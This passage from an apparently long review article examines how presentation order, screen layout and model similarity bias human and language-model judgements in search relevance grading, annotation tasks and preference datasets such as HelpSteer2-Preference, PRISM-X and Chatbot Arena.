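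All these figures come from a corrected version of the study. Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2022) explain in *Corrected Evaluation Results* that the grading software identified each document by its query and its place in the list. Because every query had two lists, the software recorded the grades from the shuffled lists against the wrong documents. The four students with a shuffled list all saw the same one, so the bug scrambled their grades in the same way and would have largely preserved the agreement between them. But it made those grades almost useless for comparing search systems, which would have made prioritising look better than it was. Based on the corrected results, the researchers think prioritising's advantage in producing stable rankings is probably too small to matter.

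The researchers discovered the bug, which had also affected other evaluations, while grading documents for queries they had written themselves. Sakai, Tao and colleagues' follow-up, *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, compared their own grades on 50 queries with those of two outside groups. The outsiders always worked from a prioritised list, while each query's author saw either a prioritised or a shuffled one. Of the documents that the author considered relevant, 24% were rejected by at least one outsider when the author had a prioritised list, and 39% when the author had a shuffled one.

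This fits the idea that people who see documents in the same order judge them more similarly. However, the statistical test overstates the significance of the result because it treats about 3,200 documents as independent when they came from 50 queries and seven authors. When agreement was measured query by query, the difference was not significant.

The case for prioritising is therefore weak, because it saves little time per document and some of the agreement it produces may be shared bias. Shuffling is safer. One document can still affect the grade of the next, but the effect won't consistently favour the same kind of document as long as each assessor gets a different shuffle.

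### Threshold priming in language models

Language models can also be inconsistent when they grade several documents in one prompt. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapted Scholer's design to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. Each prompt contained four or eight passages that were either excellent or useless, followed by four or eight passages that human assessors had given a 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers ran 20 trials for each of ten queries.

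With four passages in each part, all four models tended to score the later passages lower when the earlier ones were excellent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 did so at every length tested. The larger Llama 2 showed no significant difference when four passages preceded eight, and a slight effect in the opposite direction when eight preceded eight. This opposite effect barely reached significance (p = 0.049) and could easily be chance. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

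Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling models to imitate people with particular personalities. They tested GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, all old models by then, on 49 queries. For each personality, they counted how many of eight set-ups had a smaller gap between the two conditions than without a personality prompt. High agreeableness reduced the gap in all eight set-ups for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism was more consistent, reducing the gap in six set-ups for every model.

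These counts don't measure whether the grades were right, which the researchers acknowledge they did not test. For example, a model that gave every passage a 2 would show no priming. Grading each passage in a separate prompt is a simpler remedy because the model has no earlier passages to compare it with, but it requires more calls.

### Do wrong grades change which engine wins?

Search researchers have long known that assessors disagree, but many have not been very worried about it. Voorhees found in 2000 that replacing one assessor's grades with another's changed many individual judgements but left the ranking of search systems quite stable. Cyril Cleverdon had reached a similar conclusion about three decades earlier. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) also found no evidence that disagreement between assessors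 could overturn the ranking in a 2016 TREC evaluation.

The explanation is mostly averaging. An engine's score combines results from many queries, so errors unrelated to which engine found a document tend to cancel out. A strict assessor also usually lowers every engine's score.

The software bug provided an accidental test of this by making half of the eight grades for each document wrong in one NTCIR evaluation. Sakai and colleagues report that the same three systems were still statistically the best on nDCG after the grades were corrected. The only change among the three was that two swapped places, with corrected scores of 0.6869 and 0.6866.

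Such random errors rarely move a bad system into first place, but they can hide real differences between systems, as they did in an evaluation from the previous round. On a measure that mainly rewards finding a good result early, no two of the 20 systems differed significantly under the faulty grades. Under the corrected grades, 15 systems were significantly better than at least two others.

The quality of the assessors matters too. In the follow-up by Sakai and colleagues, professional labellers spent 41 seconds on each document and students spent 21. The researchers used each group's grades to rank 18 systems on 25 queries. Under nDCG, the professionals' ranking ordered about 20 of the 153 pairs of systems differently from the query authors' ranking, and the students' ranking ordered about 39 differently. The margins of error overlap because there were so few queries, but other measures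 showed the same pattern.

When the researchers reconsidered documents that they had rejected but both outside groups had accepted, they decided that almost half were relevant after all. An annotator who disagrees with an expert is therefore not always wrong.

Averaging does not remove an error that favours one kind of engine, as the extra 20 reversals between shuffled and prioritised lists suggest. Averaging also helps less with a reward model, which has to score individual texts. A company comparing two chatbots over thousands of prompts can tolerate many random mistakes, but if it trains a reward model on the same judgements, there may be few other judgements to offset a mistake about an unusual kind of output.

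### From grading documents to comparing outputs

Assessors can also compare two documents side by side. Carterette and colleagues argued for this in 2008, with evidence that assessors find preferences easier to give than grades. When assessors compare documents, they have no extreme grades to save for later, and drifting standards affect their judgments less.

In *Presentation bias is significant in determining user preference for search results*, Bar-Ilan, Keenoy and colleagues asked 65 people to choose, for each of 12 queries, between the search engine's own ordering of ten results and an artificial ordering of the same results. The way the researchers presented the results significantly affected which ordering people preferred.

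Threshold priming could also operate within a pair, because an annotator has to read one output before the other. Suppose she judges the first output accurately, but marks the second one down by a fraction $c$ of the amount by which the first exceeded her expectations, $m$. If the outputs' true qualities are $s_A$ and $s_B$, the lead she sees for A is

$$s_A - s_B + c\,(s_A - m)\ \text{ if she reads A first,}\qquad s_A - s_B - c\,(s_B - m)\ \text{ if she reads B first.}$$

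Let $c$ be 0.3 and $m$ be 0. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.8, A leads by 0.5 when she reads it first but trails by 0.04 when she reads it second. If both outputs are disappointing, with A worth −0.8 and B worth −1, A wins only when she reads it second.

This model is simple, and an annotator who rereads the first output may correct the error. But if the model is right, the first output has an advantage when both are good and a disadvantage when both are bad. In a dataset with both kinds of pair, first and second outputs might each win half the time even though order decided many of the close comparisons. An even split between positions is therefore weak evidence that order does not matter.

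InstructGPT's procedure is the closest parallel to the older experiments. Before ranking a set of outputs, annotators rated each one from 1 to 7, the scale on which people appeared to hedge in 1988. An annotator who gives a superb first story a 5 to leave room for something better may later give an equally good story a 6, and then rank the second story higher. She can go back and change the 5, but students in the NTCIR experiment could also revise their grades, and on average they did so only about four to eight times per list of 200 documents.

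In 2013 Chouldechova and Mease found that people chose the better page of Google results more reliably when the query was their own. Most of InstructGPT's training prompts came from customers, so its contractors were mostly judging answers to other people's prompts. By that standard, the participants in PRISM were better placed to judge, because they rated answers to messages they had written themselves.

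The comparison is weaker for how long a threshold lasts. Scholer's assessors read 20 documents on one query before the researchers measured the effect, whereas an annotator sees at most nine outputs before moving on to a new prompt. The new prompt may reset her expectations, or an average answer may still disappoint her after a morning of excellent ones. The document experiments don't show which is more likely, because the researchers measured the effect among documents for the same query.

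## Annotation experiments with people and with language models

Order effects also appear when people label text to train machine-learning models. Researchers can check whether a change in the labeling task affects a model trained on the labels. In one series of experiments, annotators had the simple task of deciding whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

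### The same questions on different screens

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) builds on an experiment that some of the team had published a year earlier. Annotators who saw a question about hate speech and one other question on the same screen found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets. When each question had its own screen, annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets if the hate speech question came first and in 39.3% if it came second.

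For the new experiment, about 900 Americans each labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

| Version of the task | Called offensive | Called hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
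| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Putting the questions on two screens raised the share of tweets that annotators called offensive by about seven percentage points. In the earlier experiment, it lowered that share from 40.0% to about 35%. The number of screens therefore affects the labels, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

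Effort may explain the low rates on the single screen, where an annotator could dismiss a tweet with one click on "neither". Effort does affect other annotation work. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes an experiment in which people checked labels they thought an AI had produced. They corrected fewer labels when they also had to supply the right value for each error they flagged.

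In the last two versions of the tweet task, annotators went through all their tweets twice and said yes to each question less often when it came in the second round. They may have been tired by then, or the tweets may have seemed milder on a second reading.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, an older language model, to classify tweets using the labels from each version. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, so guessing scores 50%. On test labels from all five versions, the offensive-language classifier scored 77.2% when trained on labels from the single screen, and between 79.2% and 80.2% when trained on labels from the other versions. It also did worst when the test labels came from the single screen, which suggests that those labels were noisier as well as stricter. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1% to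 70.4%.

These differences are modest given how much the label rates varied. The classifiers also did no better on test labels from their own version of the task than on labels from the other versions.

### From the first tweet to the fiftieth

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) used the same data to study whether labels changed as annotators worked through their tweets. They analysed 44,550 annotations by 908 people. Annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

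The researchers suspect that fatigue or boredom caused the declines. Every version of the task required the same number of judgements, and they found no pattern to which versions had the steepest declines. But they cannot confirm this, because everyone who received a given batch of 50 tweets saw them in the same order.

Suppose the last tweet in a batch is a mild joke and the one before it is a vicious insult. All 15 annotators read the joke last, right after the insult. If they call it harmless, they may be tired, the insult may have made the joke seem mild, or the joke may be harmless. If each annotator had seen the batch in a different random order, the researchers could have compared the joke's labels when it came early or late, and when it followed harsh or gentle tweets.

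Context could also produce a steady decline across all batches. Annotators who have read dozens of offensive tweets may gradually raise their standard for what counts as offensive, much as search assessors became stricter after seeing a run of relevant documents.

The fixed order also makes the decline less certain. The researchers shuffled each batch only once, so if the more offensive tweets happened to land near the beginning, all 15 annotators saw them there. The published standard errors are about right for 44,550 independent labels. But if two people's labels for the same tweet have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, and the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The decline in hate speech labels could then easily be due to chance, while the decline in offensive-language labels would still be significant, but barely.

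A more direct test for context effects is to check whether each label depends on the one before. In 2017, Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn ran this check on three crowdsourced datasets and found clear evidence of dependence. The test works best when the items are in random order, because similar items placed next to each other would also produce correlated labels.

### Rating one output or choosing between two

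The format of the question may also matter when people judge AI outputs. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, took 500 pairs of outputs from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Thirteen annotators rated the outputs one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the two outputs in each pair and could call them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences, so an output rated 5 beat one rated 4.

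| Result of the two formats | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance, given how often each produced a tie or a win. Most disagreements involved a tie in one format. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

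Different people did the rating and the comparing, so disagreement between the two formats does not by itself show that they measure different things. People who use the same format also disagree. Bansal and colleagues checked how often one annotator's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63.1% agreement between the formats. The two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between formats is ordinary disagreement between people.

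The researchers also asked some annotators to explain their judgements. They conclude that people rate dense answers more highly but favour accuracy when they compare answers. Yet in one of their examples, the annotators comparing outputs chose the denser answer, while those rating them penalised it for being dense. The feedback format may well change what annotators look for, but the effect is not consistent across these examples.

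The two formats were more likely to choose opposite winners when a pair's ratings were close. The average difference in ratings was 1.58 points when the formats agreed on the winner and 1.28 points when they disagreed.

Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings and comparisons from GPT-3.5, then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 outputs. Human annotators compared these picks with outputs from an older OpenAI model. The picks won 45.1% of the time when the reward model was trained on comparisons and 39.2% when it was trained on ratings. When annotators rated the outputs instead, the reward model trained on ratings did better, but by less than one point. The researchers conclude that reward models do better when their picks are evaluated in the format the models were trained on. With only 553 test prompts, a lead of less than a point could easily be chance, so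 the evidence that this holds for ratings is weak.

### Showing people the same pair in both orders

Researchers usually measure a position effect with a swap test, in which an annotator judges a pair of outputs, then judges it again with the order reversed. If she chooses the output shown first each time, her choice depended on position.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on 75 crowd workers. Each worker received one question and 15 pairs of answers to it, and saw every pair in both orders. Workers were instructed to open answer A before answer B and could not choose a tie.

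On average, workers chose the same position both times for 20% of pairs, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who flipped a coin would choose the first output both times for 25% of pairs and the second output both times for another 25%.

Koo and colleagues give only the larger of the two human figures, without saying whether it refers to the first position or the second. If workers also chose the other position both times for 20% of pairs, they were inconsistent but had no overall preference. If they did so for only 5% of pairs, the favoured position won 57.5% of all comparisons. Based on the published figure, that share could be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

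Memory may also have hidden part of the effect. Each worker made 30 comparisons about the same question, so she could easily recognise a pair and repeat her earlier choice.

A misleading hint had a clearer effect on people than position did. Another group of workers saw a false note saying that 85% of people believed one of the answers was better. For 47% of pairs, they chose whichever answer the note named, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

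In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare machine translations. They decided against a human swap test because they worried that people would remember sentences or earlier judgements when the same pairs came back in reverse. They tested language models instead, and say that a study of human position bias would be valuable if someone could solve the memory problem.

One solution is to show each order to different people. This would measure the average position effect without repetition, though it would not reveal which individuals would change their minds. Another is to wait before showing the pair again in the swapped order, but people contradict themselves even when nothing has changed. In the small study of chatbot memory described earlier, participants repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. A delayed swap test would therefore need a control group that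 saw the pairs again in the original order.

### Swap tests on language models

Swap tests are much easier with language models, because a model that judges each pair in a separate conversation has no access to the previous conversation. Koo and colleagues ran this kind of test on 16 models. The table shows how often some of them chose the same position in both orders.

| Judge | First position both times | Second position both times |
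|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 3% |
| InstructGPT | 14% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32% | 17% |
| Alpaca 13B | 0% | 82% |
| Baize 7B | 0% | 95% |

All these models are now obsolete, but the table is still useful because it includes both directions, which the human results lack. GPT-4 changed its choice in 23% of pairs, but the two directions partly cancelled out, so it chose the first output in only about 55% of comparisons. Baize's choices hardly depended on the content.

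Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, added a control by giving models the same prompt three times. GPT-4 gave its most common answer 97% of the time, but when the outputs were swapped, it chose the same one only 82% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were almost 100% and 76%. Most of the changes after a swap were therefore due to position. Human studies need the same control, because people are much less consistent when they repeat a judgment.

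A model's preferred position can also change with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no overall preference on one benchmark, but leaned towards the second position on another. Adding a third output made some models much less consistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the same output in every order 70% of the time with two outputs, but only 34% of the time with three.

Position effects also appear in more recent tests. Gao and colleagues asked seven models to compare English-to-Chinese translations on faithfulness, fluency and style. On average, about a third of the judgements changed when the order of the translations was swapped. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was more consistent than most, with 71% to 81% of its judgements unchanged. But these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rate may be quite different for the best models of late 2026.

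When DeepSeek-R1's judgements on the three criteria were combined into an overall verdict, 76.5% of the verdicts stayed the same after the order was swapped. Its agreement with human annotators changed only from 65.3% to 65.9%. Accuracy can therefore be similar in both orders even when many verdicts change, because the new mistakes and the new correct answers cancel out.

### Breaking a tie or reversing a preference

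An annotator who thinks two outputs are equally good may break the tie by picking the first, which does little harm if each output is equally likely to come first. It is more serious if she prefers the second output but picks the first because of its position. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) call this a distortion in *Fragile Preferences*, and show that an ordinary swap test cannot distinguish it from tie-breaking.

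In their example, a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, but adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It picks A when A is first (5.2 against 5.1) and B when B is first (5.3 against 5), so it looks indifferent even though it slightly prefers B.

Adding randomness can reveal the hidden preference. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their answers are. Suppose a higher temperature adds a random number between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the first option. When A comes first, it now wins 62.5% of the time, and when B comes first, it wins 87.5% of the time. Averaged over both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time.

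Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B for order effects by having them choose paint colours for a child's room. The colours came from four groups, ranging from ideal to harsh. At temperature zero, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every group. At a higher temperature, the models showed a significant preference for one colour over another in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and group, so in most cases position had been overriding a real preference.

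People have no temperature setting to adjust, and pooled votes don't show whether annotators who follow position also have a preference. Suppose 68% of annotators choose output A when it comes first and 48% choose it when it comes second. The difference may come from 20% of annotators who have no preference and always choose the first output. The average of the two results, 58%, is then a fair summary of opinion. But the same 20% may slightly prefer A and still choose whichever output comes first. In that case 68% of annotators prefer A, and averaging the two orders understates its lead.

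Letting annotators declare a tie would help separate these cases, because people with no preference would no longer have to pick one of the outputs. Koo and colleagues gave language models this option. One Cohere model declared ties in 33% of comparisons, and the share of pairs in which it favoured the same position both times fell from 33% to 8%. GPT-4 and ChatGPT almost never declared a tie, and their position effects hardly changed. Either they had real preferences that position could override, or they were reluctant to call anything a tie.

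### Why close pairs are the most vulnerable

Position should matter most when two outputs are close in quality, even if coming first gives the same advantage in every pair. Suppose coming first adds 0.2 to an output's log-odds of winning, and coming second subtracts 0.2. If the outputs are equally good, each wins 55% of the time when it is first and 45% when it is second, a difference of 10 points. If one output would win 90% of the time without the position effect, it wins about 92% of the time when it is first and 88% when it is second, a difference of only about 4 points.

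Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments. Changing an option's position could change how strongly a model preferred it, but this changed the ranking only when the model was nearly indifferent. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two also changed the strength of preference between those two, which violates Luce's choice axiom.

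Shi and colleagues also found that models were less consistent when answers were closer in quality. However, part of this relationship comes from how they measured quality. They used how often an answer won, and counted a judgement as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. A judge that always chose the first answer would therefore make all the answers look equally good.

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using human judgements to measure difficulty. They called a pair easy if all three annotators agreed and hard if only two did. Averaged across the seven models, consistency was lower on hard pairs in three of six comparisons and higher in the other three. This is evidence against a simple link between difficulty and position effects, but annotators can disagree for reasons other than the two translations being close in quality. For example, one may care more about a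 mistranslated name and another about an awkward sentence. The models could also declare ties, so they could give a consistent answer even when two translations were equally good.

The direction of the effect may also depend on quality. Yin and colleagues found that models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. They saw this with both job applicants' résumés and colours, although the dividing line between good and poor differed between models. Threshold priming within a pair, as described earlier, would produce the same pattern in people, but Yin and colleagues know of no earlier report of it. Testing for it would require sorting the pairs by quality before comparing positions.

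## What released preference datasets show

Released preference datasets record people's ordinary judgments of AI outputs, and the largest contain enough votes to detect small effects. They are harder to interpret than experiments because the order of the outputs may depend on which model wrote them, and the pairs shown may depend on earlier votes.

### A small advantage for the last output

Annotators for Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) slightly favoured the second of two outputs. The researchers collected and averaged preferences in much the same way as for the later HelpSteer3-Preference, with no option to call two outputs equal. Before comparing the outputs, annotators rated each one on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. The average preference favoured the second output in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and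 was zero in the remaining 22%.

The second output therefore won 53.3% of the decided tasks, a log-odds of ln(41.6/36.5) ≈ 0.13. With about 7,100 decided tasks, chance alone would rarely move the share more than 1.2 points from 50%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second outputs, or that annotators may favour what they read last. In the ratings that annotators gave before comparing the outputs, the second output also scored higher for helpfulness more often than the first (39.3% of tasks against 33.9%). This doesn't show which explanation is right, because a better output deserves a higher rating, and a bias in the ratings would probably carry over into the comparison.

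The strength of the preferences is more informative. Among "slightly better" verdicts, the second output led by 18.5% to 14.8%, a log-odds of 0.22. Among stronger verdicts, it led by 23.1% to 21.7%, or 0.06. If the second outputs were a little better on average, their lead should be largest among the strong preferences, just as a small difference in average height between two groups is most obvious among the very tall. The pattern looks more like annotators who saw little difference, had to choose, and tended to pick the second output. Having to choose can't fully explain this, though, because annotators could give two outputs the same helpfulness rating and still leaned towards the second.

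Randomising the positions rules out stronger models as the explanation. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people who had contributed to PRISM two years earlier. In each of four rounds, a participant talked to four models side by side and then ranked them. The software shuffled the models' positions, so the model in each position should have ranked first about 25% of the time. The model in the last position ranked first in 28.6% of rankings, and those in the other three positions in 23.2% to 24.1%. The odds of ranking first were 1.19 times as high in the last position as in the first position, a difference of about 0.17 in log-odds, which is similar in size to the tilt in HelpSteer2-Preference.

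Participants could talk to the models in any order, so the model in the last position was not necessarily the last one they read. The researchers suggest that people whose languages are written from left to right pay slightly more attention to the right of the screen. They also had GPT-4o, now an old model, play each participant and hold its own conversations. GPT-4o showed a much stronger bias in the opposite direction, ranking the first position best 44.9% of the time and the last position 7.2%.

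### When Stack Exchange shuffled tied answers

Collecting human judgements is expensive, and Kirk and colleagues note in their paper on the original PRISM dataset that some developers have instead scraped preferences from Reddit and Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow is a site for programming questions, where users vote on each other's answers. Its network, Stack Exchange, listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest until August 2009, when it began ordering them randomly.

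Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, treated this change as a natural experiment. If older answers won votes purely on merit, shuffling them should not have affected their share. Their analysis covered votes for one of exactly two tied answers, on questions where the asker had not yet accepted an answer. It included about 200,000 Stack Overflow votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it.

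The older answer was up to 30% more likely to win the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. On pages with 15 answers, for example, it won about 45% of votes when it came first and 35% when the order was random. The 35% is an average over both orders, so the older answer presumably won about 25% when it came second. Moving from second place to first raised its log-odds of winning by about 0.9, or 0.45 relative to a neutral presentation. That is more than three times the tilt in HelpSteer2-Preference.

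The position effect grew with the number of answers on the page. Voters also tended to prefer the older answer on short pages and the newer one on long pages, regardless of the order. An earlier study of the same change found no significant position effect, apparently because it pooled pages of all lengths.

A comparison of votes before and after a change is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, since the site's users may have changed too. Burghardt and colleagues reached the same conclusions using only the six months on either side of the change. The data give the day of each vote but not the time, so the researchers had to estimate how many answers each voter could see.

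They backed this up with a randomised test, in which paid workers chose the best answers to questions from a forum for people learning English. When workers saw two answers in random order, they favoured the second. When they saw eight, they favoured the ones near the top. Another group saw the answers sorted by made-up scores, which were displayed with the highest at the top. These workers chose the top answer 58% of the time when there were two, and one of the top four 68% of the time when there were eight. Apart from determining the order, the size of the score made no detectable difference.

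The last output therefore had an advantage in HelpSteer2-Preference's pairs, in these pairs, and among PRISM-X's four conversations, while the top one did in a list of eight. Satisficing could explain the reversal, because most people will read two answers and remember the second more clearly, but some will stop partway through eight. If so, annotators who rank nine outputs may have the opposite bias from annotators who compare two, and applying the same position correction to both datasets would make one of them worse.

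Stack Exchange votes are also a problem as preference data because the site puts higher-scoring answers nearer the top, so an answer that takes an early lead gets a better position and then more votes. On the network's non-technical sites, when a page had two answers, votes depended on position almost exactly as they did in the experiment, where the order was arbitrary. Preference labels based on these scores therefore partly record which answer got ahead first.

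### Votes between related models

Chatbot Arena has released far more judgements of AI outputs than HelpSteer2-Preference or PRISM-X. Visitors to the site write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Bakshi and colleagues used 1.8 million of these votes, cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024, to test the prediction that people choose between near-copies more decisively than they would if their votes depended only on one score per model.

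They labelled each pair of models as versions of one model (such as two dated releases of GPT-4), different sizes from one generation (such as Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B), other models from the same lab, or unrelated. For each type of pair, they then estimated $k$, a multiplier on the gap between the two models' scores, with $k$ set to 1 for unrelated pairs. With ties removed, $k$ was 1.37 for versions, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A $k$ of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

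Bakshi and colleagues compared each pair of models' head-to-head results with the results implied by their shared opponents. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. For unrelated models, the head-to-head log-odds were 0.99 times the implied log-odds, almost exactly the ratio of 1 that Bradley–Terry predicts. The ratio was 1.28 for different versions of the same model and 1.23 for different sizes.

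The multipliers vary with the choice of votes and the treatment of ties, but they stay above 1:

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a third possible result | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each tie as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| English prompts only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Coding prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
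| New score for every model each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Without models whose family was unclear | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.12 |

Arena shows new models especially often, and often against their predecessors, so changes in voters or models over time could make comparisons between related models look unusually decisive. But in the two timing checks, the multipliers hardly change when each model gets a new score every week, and unrelated models that launched within 14 days of each other have a multiplier of 0.99.

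The figure for versions is the least certain. It comes from only 17 pairs, has a 95% interval of 1.20 to 1.76, and depends most on how ties are treated. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% between unrelated models. So they either saw no clear difference between two versions or preferred one quite reliably. A later release of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these differ significantly from 1, but each is uncertain on its own.

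Similar wording may explain part of the effect. In the later release, votes were more decisive between models that worded their answers alike, and family labels added almost no predictive power beyond this similarity. In a set of 2024 votes, similar formatting, especially the use of lists, was the best predictor of decisiveness, and family labels still improved the prediction. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both datasets.

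Correcting for all this barely changes the leaderboard. The average model moves by 2.2 Elo points, which changes its win rate in a close contest by about 0.3 percentage points, and no related pair swaps places. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so the scores depend mostly on those. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, because ordinary scores put the log-odds of a win about 9% too close to zero, which represents even odds. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points, however many the lab collected.

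Even this improvement is hard to carry over to new models. Bakshi and colleagues fitted the multipliers to the 2024 votes and applied them unchanged to related pairs in the later release, but could not establish that the multipliers predicted winners better than ordinary scores did.

### Outputs on the same screen

Arena selected its pairs partly on the basis of earlier votes. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, compared every pair of its six models about 500 times. Bakshi and colleagues' analysis of it, which also allowed for an advantage to the output shown first, found a multiplier of 1.47 for the one pair of sizes and 1.11 for models from the same lab. These estimates point the same way as Arena's, but the interval for sizes runs from 0.83 to 2.37.

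PRISM shows the correlations more directly, because participants rated up to four outputs on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues measured how far each rating was above or below that model's average, then checked whether ratings on the same screen tended to deviate in the same direction. The correlation was 0.14 for unrelated models, 0.33 for models from the same lab, 0.27 for different sizes of the same model and 0.50 for different versions of it.

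The correlation of 0.14 between unrelated models probably reflects things that affect every output on the screen, such as a difficult prompt or a generous participant. These have little effect on comparisons because an equal shift in every rating cancels out. The extra correlation between related models does matter. In Thurstone's model, correlations of 0.50 for versions of the same model and 0.14 for unrelated models imply a multiplier of √(0.86/0.50) ≈ 1.31 for versions, close to Arena's 1.37. But there were only two pairs of versions, and one of them, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, sometimes gave identical answers. Leaving out those screens reduced the gap between the two correlations only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.30.

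PRISM also contains some evidence that near-copies split votes when they compete with an unrelated output. The odds of people choosing the unrelated output over Claude 2.0 were about 1.5 times as high when Claude 2.1 was also on the screen, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.0. Including the other pair of versions made the result uncertain, and there was no sign of vote-splitting between model sizes or between other models from the same lab. The human evidence against Luce's axiom in this dataset is therefore limited to one pair of models from 2023.

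The near-copies most relevant to reward models are two outputs from one model for the same prompt. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in 177,467 comparisons, mostly of summaries of Reddit posts, that Stiennon and colleagues had released. The multiplier for two summaries from the same model was 1.17, with a 95% interval of 1.08 to 1.24. But it was only 1.02 in the comparisons from the training data and 1.08 in the rest, and neither differed clearly from 1. Votes between model-written summaries were also less decisive when the summaries were closer in meaning, the opposite of what one would expect from Arena.

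A simulation adds to the doubts. When the researchers planted a known multiplier in artificial votes, their estimates were off by as much as half the size of the effect they were looking for. They call the test inconclusive, which seems right. The Arena result is good evidence about comparisons between models, but it doesn't justify using 1.37 to correct a reward model trained on several outputs from one model.

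### The menu test, prompt by prompt

Arena never shows three answers at once, so Bakshi and colleagues ran the experiment with language-model judges described earlier. A near-copy raised the odds of an unrelated answer against the remaining related answer by about 10% when the researchers pooled all the prompts, but by only about 3% within prompts. The 3% figure is an average across judges with different results. The increase was about 13% for both GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, while the other two judges tended slightly in the opposite direction.

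Pooling can produce a shift even if every choice obeys Luce's axiom. Suppose a judge sees two prompts and chooses each answer with probability proportional to its weight. On the first prompt, related models A and B each have a weight of 4, the outsider has 1 and an unrelated model has 2. On the second, A and B each have a weight of 1, the outsider has 4 and the unrelated model still has 2.

| Answers on offer | A's average share | Outsider's average share | Odds of outsider against A |
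|---|---|---|---|
| A, outsider, unrelated model | 36% | 36% | 1.00 |
| A, outsider, B | 31% | 39% | 1.27 |

On each prompt, the odds of choosing the outsider over A are the same whichever third answer is present. Pooled across prompts, those odds still rise when B is present, because B is strong on the same prompt as A and takes votes there that would mostly have gone to A.

The real models did tend to succeed on the same prompts. The win rates of two versions had a correlation of 0.35 across prompts, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. The same mechanism could account for some of the Arena result, where nearly every vote concerns a different prompt. Bakshi and colleagues tried to rule this out by sorting prompts into 20 topics and scoring each model separately on each topic. The multipliers rose slightly, but a topic still contains many prompts on which related models could do well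 or badly together.

### Do people give the same score twice?

All these analyses assume that a judgement reflects a preference, even if a noisy one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many judgements in RLHF data reflect no stable preference at all. One PRISM participant saw the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

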